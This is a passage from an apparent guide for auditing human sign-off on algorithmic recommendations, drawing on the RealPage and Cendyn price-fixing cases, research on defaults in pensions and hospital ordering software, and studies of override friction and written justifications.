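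The government's best argument is that yesterday's rent may be the result of earlier recommendations, so a manager who keeps it isn't necessarily independent of the software. Suppose the software recommends an increase of 1.5% every day for ten days, and she accepts every other one. Her acceptance rate is 50%, and the rent has gone from $2,000 to $2,155. Her five refusals slowed the increase but didn't reverse any of it. Whether the software caused the increase still depends on what she would have charged without it, which might have been just as much in a rising market.

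A refusal also doesn't necessarily mean a lower rent. At a meeting of RealPage's users in May 2021, one landlord's representative said that the model had been too slow to respond at about a third of the communities they managed, and that they were setting rents above its recommendations. Those refusals would count in RealPage's favour as evidence of free choice, but they didn't help tenants. On refusals, the complaint is mainly concerned with managers who wanted to go lower, so a separate acceptance rate for recommended increases would be more useful.

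A national average can also conceal large differences between buildings. If landlords accepted 85% of recommendations at half the buildings and 5% at the other half, the average would be 45%, in the middle of RealPage's range. Landlords with wide auto-accept limits could have had almost no human review, while others disputed the software's recommendations every morning. Anyone auditing a single landlord needs that landlord's figures, excluding automatic acceptances.

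The 40–50% acceptance rate counts against the idea that managers in general had given up and were approving everything, since many of RealPage's users clearly turned down recommendations despite the forms and phone calls. The design may still have lowered the refusal rate from, say, 70% to 55%, or discouraged rent cuts in particular. Finding out would take a comparison that the complaint's acceptance figures don't include, such as acceptance rates before and after RealPage changed the screen, or one based on daily records of managers' decisions like those economists have obtained from European hotels.

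### Where the 80% and 90% come from

Press reports and private lawsuits have often put RealPage's acceptance rate much higher, at 80% or 90%. The 90% comes from an October 2022 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which attributed the number to former RealPage employees and gave it as an upper figure. The 80% was a target. In class actions that began a few days later, renters alleged that RealPage urged landlords to adopt its prices at least 80% of the time.

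The "80–90%" that people repeat combines a sales target with an estimate from memory, and neither is a measured average. The former employees may still have been right if they were thinking of particular clients or a looser definition of acceptance. More than 85% of final prices were within 5% of the recommendation, and someone who counted small adjustments as acceptance might well have remembered that as "about 90%". A buyer who hears a figure like this should ask how close a price must be to the recommendation to count as accepted, which recommendations and what period the figure covers, and whether it includes recommendations that no person saw.

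A separate 90% comes from hotel software, and in that case the plaintiffs said that the vendor had advertised it.

### Gibson v. Cendyn

Cendyn sells GuestRev, a program that recommends room rates to hotels at least once a day. Guests who stayed on the Las Vegas Strip sued Cendyn and several hotel operators, claiming that the software had pushed up prices. They alleged that Cendyn had repeatedly told potential customers, on its website and in marketing materials, that hotels accepted GuestRev's recommendations 90% of the time. They also cited an "autopilot" setting that sent the recommended rates straight into a hotel's own system.

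The plaintiffs acknowledged in their pleadings that hotels often rejected the recommendations. That can be consistent with a 90% acceptance rate, because a hotel with 20 types of room would get at least 7,300 recommendations a year and, if it accepted 90%, would still reject at least 730, or two a day. But the plaintiffs needed to show more than frequent agreement with the software. A Nevada federal court dismissed their original complaint in October 2023 and the amended one in May 2024 (Inside Class Actions, *No Dice*, 2024).

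The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* in August 2025. Judge Bea's opinion (2025) depended on what the licences required the hotels to do. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that a hotel had to adopt GuestRev's rates, or that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Each hotel had bought the software independently and could still compete on price. The court concluded that the licences didn't restrain trade in hotel rooms, even if prices rose after the hotels bought them.

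The court was ruling on the complaint, so it never examined how hotel staff used the software. The 90% figure was a claim about Cendyn's customers in general, and Bea notes that the record doesn't show how often the hotels being sued adopted the recommendations.

According to the opinion, a revenue manager could change a rate recommended by GuestRev only if she had "override permissions". This requirement didn't affect the result, but it would matter a great deal to an auditor. The plaintiffs didn't say in their complaint which employees had these permissions or how they got them.

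A hotel can therefore be free to refuse a recommendation while the employee looking at the screen is not. The court needed to know only whether the licence bound the hotel for the antitrust claim, but someone judging whether a sign-off is real needs to know whether the employee can refuse. If the only person with permission to refuse is a director who visits once a month, nobody at the hotel can reject a rate on most days. RealPage's process, as alleged, had a milder form of this problem. The landlord had the final say on every rent, but a property manager who wanted to reject a recommendation might have to persuade an advisor and her own boss.

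In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the plaintiffs' appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports. The denial left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agreed with it.

### The same software in Atlantic City

Three months later, on July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reached a different result in a case about Cendyn's software. It revived a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels who had accused the hotels of fixing prices through the software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of this kind go forward.

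The hotels and Cendyn had argued that each hotel could override any price recommendation. The Paul, Weiss memo *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) explains that this didn't end the case because competitors break the law when they agree on prices, even if they don't always stick to them. The court held that the hotels' alleged acceptance of 90% of the recommendations supported an inference that they had agreed.

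Besides the acceptance rate, the plaintiffs alleged that room rates had risen by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. That is odd for a casino, which also loses gambling revenue when rooms are empty. They alleged that the hotels knew their competitors used the software and that it drew on private data from all of them. The court found these allegations plausible enough for the case to proceed but did not decide whether they were true.

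Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts that could bring the question to the Supreme Court. The conflict is narrower than it looks, because the two cases concerned different agreements. As Paul, Weiss point out, the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, so the Ninth Circuit considered only the separate licences between each hotel and Cendyn. The Atlantic City case was about an agreement among the hotels. A hotel's right to refuse recommendations can show that its licence doesn't bind it, but doesn't rule out an understanding among the hotels.

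Still, the two cases show how a vendor can present a 90% acceptance rate to potential buyers as a sign that professionals trust the product, then point in court to the right to override as a sign that those professionals make their own decisions. Both can be true. A hotel can be free to refuse and still accept nine recommendations out of ten, perhaps because they are good, because refusing is a nuisance, or because autopilot is on and nobody is reviewing them.

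RealPage's position was different. By its own definition, landlords did not accept most recommendations, which fitted its argument that they decide for themselves. But its training material allegedly told advisors to work towards having clients accept every recommendation, which fits poorly with that argument. When a vendor defends its product by saying that customers are free to refuse recommendations, its instructions to its own staff are a good place to check whether it wants customers to use that freedom.

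Customers also have reason to worry about the vendor's advertising. The Las Vegas hotels were sued over a 90% figure that came from Cendyn, and nothing in the record showed whether it was true of them. A hotel can check such a figure against its own data if it logs each recommendation, the rate it charged, who made the decision and whether autopilot was on. But if the log shows that autopilot set nearly all the rates, the hotel will find it much harder to argue that its managers were using their judgement.

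## Check what happens if the reviewer does nothing

A hotel's autopilot is fairly easy to spot in a log. Other settings also let a recommendation take effect without anyone's decision, and some put a reviewer's name beside it. An auditor should ask the deployer for a list of these settings, then check the list by leaving a few recommendations untouched in a test copy of the software and seeing which take effect.

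Suppose the property manager gets twelve recommended rents in the morning, looks at four and leaves to deal with a burst pipe. The vendor's screen design determines what happens to the other eight.

| Setting | What happens to the eight rents | What the log probably shows |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept | Those within the limits take effect at once | An automatic acceptance, or the name of whoever switched the function on |
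| Time-out | All eight take effect at the deadline | Acceptances at the same minute every day |
| Pre-ticked boxes | Nothing, until she returns and presses "submit", which adopts every rent still ticked | Her name beside all twelve |
| Pre-filled values | Nothing, until she confirms each flat, which adopts the software's figure unless she types another | Her name beside each one |

When boxes are pre-ticked and values pre-filled, the reviewer still has to click, but her click can approve rents she never read. The vendor could just as easily design a time-out so that unanswered recommendations lapse and yesterday's rents stay in place.

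The auditor also needs to know who chose each setting. Vendors ship software with default settings, such as RealPage's auto-accept limits, and a deployer may never have looked at them. The software's change history should show who last changed a setting and when. If nobody at the deployer changed it, the vendor decided which recommendations would skip review.

### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why people tend to keep a default, drawn from earlier work by Dinner and colleagues. Keeping the default takes less effort, people read it as advice, and they judge the other options against it.

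The first reason applies to a busy reviewer. If the rent is already in the box, she can accept it with no effort, but she has to think and type to enter a different one.

Advice is, if anything, a stronger reason at work than in a shop. A consumer has to guess that a pre-ticked box reflects somebody's opinion, whereas the manager's screen calls the figure a recommendation. Even a figure without that label can look like expert advice. In *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, an interview study of hospital prescribers, a trainee explained that the preset number looked like the right amount for the operation: "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." (Epic is a widely used health records program.)

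Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. A manager who knows that the vendor earns more when she accepts a recommendation might therefore check it more carefully. But just telling her that the box is pre-filled probably won't help. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, reports that people respond to nudges (design changes that steer a choice without removing any option) just as much when they are told about them.

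The third reason can work for or against the software, depending on which number the vendor puts in the box. If the box contains yesterday's rent of $2,000, with the recommended $2,060 beside it, raising the rent is a change from the default. If the box already contains $2,060, keeping yesterday's rent looks like giving up $60 a month. People generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so the vendor's choice can tilt the decision.

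To find out which reason matters most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two raters score how strongly each study's design would have triggered each one. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like advice or like the existing state of affairs, but effort made no measurable difference. Refusing was easy in most of the studies, so effort may still matter. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pooled 184 results in which designers had made a behaviour easier or harder, and changes in effort had the largest effect of the six kinds it compared.

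### What survives the dispute about nudges

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. According to White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, 86% joined when enrolment was the default and 50% when it wasn't. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the preset contribution rate and investment fund, which few earlier employees had picked. This second finding is closer to a reviewer's situation, because the employees could have set their own figure but accepted one chosen for them.

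The effect on saving shrinks over time as people change jobs, withdraw their savings and opt out of scheduled increases (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024, *Smaller than We Thought?*). An earlier version of that paper, which covers nine retirement plans, put the lasting gain from automatic enrolment at 0.6% of income (Laibson and Beshears, 2024). In the plans that raised contributions by default, only 39% of employees accepted the first increase. Many people can resist a default when it recurs and visibly costs them money.

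Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results on defaults, covering 73,675 people. In the 38 sets that measured a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share choosing it by an average of 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Of the 58 sets, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed the opposite effect.

An average like this may be too high because of publication bias. Researchers are less likely to write up a study that found nothing, and journals are less likely to print it. This became a heated dispute after *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 400 results on nudges of all kinds. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) adjusted the same data for that bias, and the average almost vanished. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis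 of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but smaller drop across 269 earlier meta-analyses, which also covered incentives. The effects below are in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare studies with different outcomes.

| Analysis | What it covers | Average effect | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults only | 0.68 | 0.80 |
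| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Nudges that change how options are arranged, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (plausible range 0 to 0.43) |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Nudges, incentives and other interventions | 0.17 | 0.06 |

For defaults, the correction raised the estimate because the method suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about their bias checks because the results differ so much. Maier and colleagues used a newer method but didn't report defaults separately. They call the evidence undecided for the group that includes defaults. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, their estimate for that group rose to 0.23.

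In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) are just as sceptical about nudges in general, but name defaults as an exception. They cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for that exception, so it is not independent support.

The near-zero average also has problems. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), it depends on assuming that true effects are spread evenly around their average. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, the model must then infer many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. The same data would also fit if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, object to averaging such different studies at all. The largest effect on food choices in the pool came from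 a cafeteria where staff served customers more pasta and the customers therefore ate more.

Government trials avoid much of the problem. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the results of every trial by two US "nudge units", teams that test such changes for public agencies. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, a nudge increased the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals. In the journal version, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. But they left out default changes, which only one of the government trials had tested, so the gap is weak evidence about defaults.

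Defaults therefore hold up better in the dispute than reminders or information leaflets, though the size of their effect is less certain than the 27 points suggests. Even if that number is right, it is the difference between a default of yes and a default of no. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with a forced choice, where a person has to pick an answer. White describes a study of organ donation in which 82% agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to, and 79% when they had to choose. Nearly all of the 40-point gap came from the default against donating. An auditor who compares a pre-ticked "accept" with a screen that makes the manager choose shouldn't expect the full 27 points.

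### What doctors do with pre-filled orders

Hospitals offer closer evidence. Doctors are trained to make the decisions their job requires, and they make the same kinds of decisions repeatedly. Many order drugs and tests through software that fills in part of the order.

*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review of hospital studies, covers nine changes of default, all of which shifted orders in the intended direction. Such a uniform result is a little suspicious given publication bias, and the reviewers rated three of the studies as being at serious risk of bias. But one study is hard to dismiss because the researchers also reversed the change. The hospital wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a blood transfusion. Doctors ordered one for 7% of patients under the old default and 59.4% under the new one. When the researchers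 restored the old default, the figure fell to 7.5%.

If the doctors had considered each patient, they would have had no reason to order the test for more than half of patients in one period and hardly any in the next. For about half of the patients, the software's setting determined whether they got the test. The reversal also suggests that the doctors hadn't come to prefer the test during the months when the software proposed it.

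Changing the default had a much smaller effect on opioid prescriptions in a larger and better-designed trial. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports on 36 clinics and emergency departments randomly assigned to keep their existing settings or switch to a default of 10 tablets. Across 21,331 prescriptions, the new default raised the share written for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. Patients' use of health services didn't change.

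*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that one emergency department prescribed less of its most common opioid in the four months after the preset quantity was removed altogether than in the four months before. With one site and no comparison group, the study can't rule out that prescribing was falling anyway.

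A new default's effect depends partly on what doctors were already doing. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, a new default improved compliance with national guidelines at a site where compliance had been low. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant at a site where most prescriptions already complied, though the default still saved doctors keystrokes there.

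| Change | Before | After | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count ordered by default after a transfusion | 7% of patients | 59.4%, then 7.5% once reversed | One study, on a routine test |
| Statins supplied for 90 days by default | 70.7% of prescriptions | 91.7% | Not randomised |
| Starch fluid removed from a prescribing template | 480 ml per patient | 21 ml | No comparison hospital |

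The starch result comes from Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*. Strictly speaking, they changed a menu rather than a default, since doctors at the Bristol Royal Infirmary could still prescribe the fluid elsewhere in the system. The doctors had already intended to use less of it, so the template may not explain the whole drop. Joe and colleagues mention in a footnote that defaults have also had large effects on whether doctors prescribe generic drugs.

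The statin default did some good. Statins are cholesterol-lowering drugs that people usually take for years, so a 90-day supply saves them trips to the pharmacy. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* reports that before the change, Black and Hispanic patients and those living in poorer areas were less likely to get a 90-day supply. Afterwards most of these gaps closed, and the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white patients shrank from 19.9 to 6.9 percentage points. Doctors presumably hadn't meant to treat these patients differently, and the default helped them to be consistent. The default didn't lead to more changes of drug or dose partway through a supply, which might have been a sign of waste.

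### From a doctor's order to a machine's recommendation

A pre-filled box will probably still influence a property manager who sets rents every morning after a week of use. Most research on nudges concerns people who make a choice once, often about something they haven't thought about much, but doctors see the same preset values many times. Three of the studies in the hospital review followed doctors for a year or more and found that the effect lasted.

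The hospitals' defaults were fixed values, the same 10 tablets or 90 days for every patient, and a doctor can learn when a fixed value doesn't suit. Pricing software instead produces a new figure for each floor plan every day, and the figure appears to take that floor plan into account. This probably makes it look more like advice than a fixed default does. It is also harder to second-guess, because the manager can't memorise the exceptions.

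However, the importance of the decision should make a default weaker for rents than for prescriptions. A doctor may not care much whether a patient gets 10 tablets or 12, but the rent is the manager's main decision. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the effect of a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option, which fits the small effect at the site where doctors were following the guidelines anyway. A manager with a firm view of what a flat should cost is unlikely to drop it because of a pre-filled box, but one with thirty floor plans and no firm view of most of them will probably accept the pre-filled rents.

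The hospitals also chose their defaults to bring treatment closer to what they considered good practice. A vendor that earns more when reviewers accept its recommendations might choose differently, and a doctor or manager would find its default just as easy to keep.

Consumer studies measure a default's effect by how many more people pick the option, but anyone who tests a default on an AI system should count the errors that get through. If the manager who stops 24 of the 30 wrong rents in 1,000 stopped only 12 when "accept" was already ticked, her acceptance rate would rise only slightly, from 97.6% to 98.8%, but the number of wrong rents that reach tenants would triple from 6 to 18.

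### Which default to ask for

A reviewer's silence should not always count as a rejection. The better default depends on which would do more harm, letting unchecked errors through or leaving good advice unused.

Let p again be the chance of error, but let L now include the losses to tenants and other outsiders, and let c be the loss when a good recommendation doesn't take effect. For recommendations that nobody has looked at, letting them take effect is the cheaper rule when

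**p × L < (1 − p) × c**

If the manager reviews only 700 of the 1,000 recommended rents before the deadline, the remaining 300 contain about 9 wrong rents and 291 good ones. At $500 per wrong rent, adopting all 300 loses $4,500. Letting them lapse is cheaper if each missed good rent costs less than about $15.46. If a lapse only delays the rent change by a day, the cost may well be below that. But if someone signs a year's lease tonight at an old rent that is $60 a month too low, the landlord loses $720.

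The deployer may not know p when it first buys the software, and the vendor's estimate is likely to be flattering. Letting unanswered recommendations lapse for the first few months is more cautious. It also makes a missing reviewer easier to notice, because rents stop changing and somebody asks why. If silence counts as acceptance, the software runs just as smoothly when nobody is reviewing its recommendations.

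Lapsing has a drawback too. A manager who must click 1,000 times to approve the good rents may start clicking without reading, and the log will still show 1,000 decisions as hers. To limit the clicking, the software could auto-accept small, well-tested changes, as long as the log records those as the software's decisions and the manager makes an explicit choice on the rest.

Hospitals have tried asking clinicians to make a choice. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a literature review, describes three studies by one US research group in which a prompt before an appointment told clinicians that the patient was eligible for a test, a vaccine or a drug. The clinicians ordered more cancer screening and flu vaccinations. The prompt increased statin prescribing only when the researchers also showed doctors how their prescribing compared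 with their colleagues'.

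## Compare the effort of refusing with the effort of accepting

A screen that requires the property manager to choose can still make one answer far more work than the other. Override friction is the extra time, effort or social pressure involved in overriding a recommendation rather than accepting it. An auditor can measure much of it by timing both actions.

The auditor should sit beside someone who does the job every day rather than the vendor's trainer, who will be quicker. In a test copy of the software, the reviewer accepts a typical morning's recommendations and then overrides several. The auditor times both, counts the clicks and screens, and notes what the reviewer has to write. Some of the effort comes after the reviewer has closed the screen, so the auditor can also pick twenty recent overrides and ask who heard about each one, who contacted the reviewer about it and how long that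 took.

Suppose the manager has forty recommended rents to review. She can accept them all at once in one minute. Each override takes four minutes of writing and has a one-in-four chance of leading to a 15-minute call with her supervisor.

**average time per override = 4 + ¼ × 15 = 7.75 minutes**

Ten overrides therefore take her 77.5 minutes on average. Typing a different rent takes perhaps half a minute on any screen, so about five of those minutes are unavoidable and the process adds the rest. If the chance of a call is independent for each override, her chance of completing ten without a call is under 6%.

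Timing the steps measures only part of the burden. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study the paperwork that governments demand of citizens, separate the work of complying with a procedure from the work of learning about it and the stress it causes. The manager may not know which reasons count, and she may dread the call much more than she minds losing 15 minutes, so the auditor has to ask her. Behavioural economists use the word "sludge" for friction that keeps people from doing what they want. Much of the research on sludge concerns people who face a form once, such as someone claiming a benefit, but a reviewer faces the same form every morning and can learn to avoid it by accepting the recommendation.

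### Nine hotels where copying took one click

The best evidence from software in daily use comes from *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023), accepted for publication in *Management Science*. The study covers nearly six million daily records of recommended and actual room prices at nine small, family-run hotels over about 14 months. The managers spent little of their week on pricing. The vendor, an unnamed European company, charged a fixed fee.

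When a manager logged in, she saw the current price and the recommended price for each room and date. She could accept a set of recommendations with one click. To set her own prices, she had to open another screen and type them in. If she did nothing, the old prices stayed.

Managers usually left prices alone, changing a given price about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once a week. When they did change a price, they matched the recommendation exactly in 84% of cases, and in 95% of cases if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. These percentages cover only cases where the old price had matched the old recommendation, which makes the response to a new recommendation easier to see. Across all the data, they are 67% and 86%.

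Managers are less wary of a recommendation when it is far from the current price. Garcia and colleagues explain this by managers' limited attention. A busy manager doesn't have time to look at a small recommended change. She will look at a large one even on her busiest days, when she is most likely to accept it because that is the quickest option.

The 84% leaves out the days when the manager didn't change the price. Even when a recommendation had moved by 10% or more, managers changed the price on fewer than one day in six.

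The study doesn't prove that the extra screen caused the copying, because working out a better price also takes thought, and the data can't separate the effort of thinking from the effort of typing. The researchers estimate that the additional effort of setting one's own price was about ten times the effort of attending to a recommendation and copying it. They also cite a study of a large fashion retailer by Felipe Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in which the number of prices that managers had to set strongly affected how closely they followed recommendations.

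### Why the vendor exaggerates

The vendor wanted the hotels to earn more, since it advertised its customers' revenue growth to win new business. Even so, the estimates imply that it recommended price changes about 1.2 times as large as its data suggested. If the data suggested a 5% rise, the software recommended 6%. It exaggerated cuts in much the same way as increases, so this doesn't look like an attempt to push prices up.

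The conflict arises because a price change takes time from the manager but not from the software. In the researchers' model, the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error. Suppose a price 1% away from the best one costs the hotel $1, so a price 5% away costs $25, and dealing with the price takes $30 worth of the manager's time.

1. The best price rises by 5%. An honest recommendation shows the manager that she is losing $25. Spending $30 to save $25 makes no sense, so she leaves the price alone.
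2. The vendor recommends a 6% rise instead. If she believes it, she thinks she is losing $36, so she logs in and copies it.
3. The new price is 1% too high, which costs $1. The hotel's loss has fallen from $25 to $1, and the vendor has another $24 of improvement to advertise.
4. The manager has spent $30 of her time to gain $24. She would have been $6 better off ignoring the recommendation.

After a few months she will probably notice the exaggeration. In the model, she knows how much the software usually exaggerates, so she reads 6% as 5% and again does nothing. But the vendor can't easily stop exaggerating, because she would then read 5% as about 4.2% and respond even less. The exaggeration no longer fools her, but it still produces a wrong price whenever she copies the recommendation to save time. Those wrong prices reduce the revenue that the vendor wants to show, which limits how much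 the vendor exaggerates.

The researchers never saw the vendor's algorithm, so they inferred the factor of 1.2 from what managers did. When managers typed in their own prices, a 1% change in the recommendation went with a change of only 0.72% in the typed price. Taken at face value, that implies a factor of 1.39. The model gives a lower number because managers tend to take the trouble to type a price when they know something that contradicts the software. Managers who wrongly distrusted honest recommendations could have typed much the same prices, but the model assumes this didn't happen. Still, an auditor who has found nothing wrong with the vendor's fee shouldn't conclude that its recommendations are straightforward.

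### The case for removing the manager

Garcia and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the hotels let the software set every price. Compared with never changing a price, having managers sign off on changes avoided only 1–2% of the losses from wrong prices, after counting the managers' effort. The software alone would have avoided 4–36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would come from changing prices more often, 10% from ending the exaggeration, and 10% from processing information without effort.

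By the same estimates, the manager at each of the nine hotels could have obtained more information about the right price than the software had. She might know, for instance, that the chef was on leave. But she rarely used that knowledge because using it took too long.

Full delegation discards what the manager knows, and a hotel might do better to make that knowledge easier to use. When the researchers changed the model so that managers could more often set prices with little effort, sign-off beat delegation if the manager held enough of the information. A buyer who hears that human review adds nothing should therefore ask whether anyone tried it with a screen that was easier to use.

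The 4–36% figure is also an estimate, since none of the nine hotels delegated its pricing as an experiment. The vendor supplied the data and would presumably welcome more delegation. The estimate covers the hotels' losses but not the guests'. A hotel can correct a bad room price the next day, but a tenant who signs a lease at a bad rent may pay it for a year.

### A warning that doctors could barely override

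Hospitals sometimes deliberately make an order hard to place. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial their team began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006 and published in 2010. It concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Normally, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all trainee doctors, to keep that arrangement or to get a warning that blocked the order.

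According to the warning, the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, described the override method as "deliberately inconvenient".

The warnings changed what clinicians ordered. After 57% of the 194 warnings, clinicians didn't place the order again within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group that would have triggered a warning. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

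Each month the researchers also looked for patients whose treatment the warning had disrupted, and they found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three days. The medical records showed no injury from the delays, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial early. The board had originally questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the warning would work that it didn't want to deprive the comparison group of it.

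Nobody knows whether the warning did more good than harm. The trial counted orders, and Strom and Schinnar note that counting the patients who bled would require a further review of medical records. The 194 warnings concerned only 52 patients, so four disrupted treatments is a lot. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs after the trial, and for some, such as certain people with HIV, the combination was justified. The designers had made a justified prescription almost as hard to order as a mistaken one. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, still cites these delays as a warning to designers.

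An auditor who looked only at completed overrides could easily miss patients like these, because a clinician who gives up doesn't complete one. Similarly, the rent log won't show which recommendations the manager accepted only because refusing took too long, so the auditor should ask her for examples.

### When reviewers must write down a reason

Requiring a reason is a milder kind of friction, which researchers have tested as a way to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a pilot trial in which a clinician who prescribed an antibiotic for certain respiratory infections saw a short summary of the guidelines and a box for a justification, which other clinicians could read in the patient's record. If she left the box empty, the record showed "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." If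 she cancelled the order, she didn't have to write anything.

*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that the pilot found no significant effect. A larger trial by Meeker and colleagues did find one. The medical news site MDedge reports that the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among clinicians who had to give reasons, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. The requirement to give reasons therefore explains about 7 points of the 18-point drop. A summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians attributes the control group's improvement to people changing their behaviour because they know someone is observing them.

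CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing rose in the year after the trial ended. By then only clinicians who had seen their prescribing compared with that of top performers were still doing better than the control group.

The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, gives one reason to expect an effect. People who are asked on screen to justify a choice learn that those in authority disapprove of it. The trial intended this for antibiotics, and the guidelines supported it. A vendor that asks managers for reasons only when they refuse a rent also teaches them that refusing is suspect, but no independent guideline shows that it is.

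Privacy campaigners object to a similar arrangement in IPIC, a UK Home Office tool that recommends migrants for immigration action, including detention and removal. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. With a second Home Office tool, used in reviewing the GPS tags that some migrants wear, reviewers can only accept or reject the recommendation, not choose another measure.

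In a statement quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Having no targets removes one source of pressure, but rejecting a recommendation still takes more work than accepting it. IPIC was still among the tools the Home Office was trialling or using when *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) surveyed them in October 2026.

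People who have to give many reasons may stop giving real ones. At two hospitals in Riyadh, doctors overrode 4.2 million drug warnings in about two and a half years, and the software asked for a reason each time. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that the recorded reason was "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of the overrides and "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision, for another 43%. Doctors rarely typed their own reason, and 68% of the reasons they did type were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

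Yet two pharmacists who examined 307 of the overrides judged 79% of them appropriate. A vendor therefore shouldn't treat a worthless reason as good evidence that the decision was bad or the reviewer careless.

A respectable reason doesn't prove that the decision was good, either. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction warnings in primary care, the reason clinicians chose most often was "will monitor as recommended", in 43.9% of overrides. The researchers judged about a third of all the overrides inappropriate. An auditor can test a promise to monitor by checking whether anyone monitored the patient. Similarly, if a manager cites building work as the reason for a rent decision, the auditor can check whether the work was really going on.

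Reasons are more useful when someone who can change the system reads them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 98 comments on an alert about blood pressure treatment. Some doctors wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, and others wrote that another doctor was responsible for the decision. A designer could use the first kind of comment to exclude such patients from the alert and the second to send the alert to someone else.

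### When friction is worth having

Making overrides harder usually deters both good and bad ones, as it did in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. This improves decisions overall only if the deterred overrides would have done more harm than good.

Suppose the writing and the calls deter the manager from making forty overrides a month. If thirty of those would have replaced a good rent and lost $200 each, deterring them saves $6,000. If the other ten would have replaced a bad rent and saved $500 each, deterring them costs $5,000. The deployer then comes out $1,000 ahead, before counting the time managers spend on the remaining overrides. If the split were twenty and twenty, the extra steps would save $4,000 and cost $10,000. The deployer can estimate the split by letting some managers override without the extra steps for a while and tracking the results.

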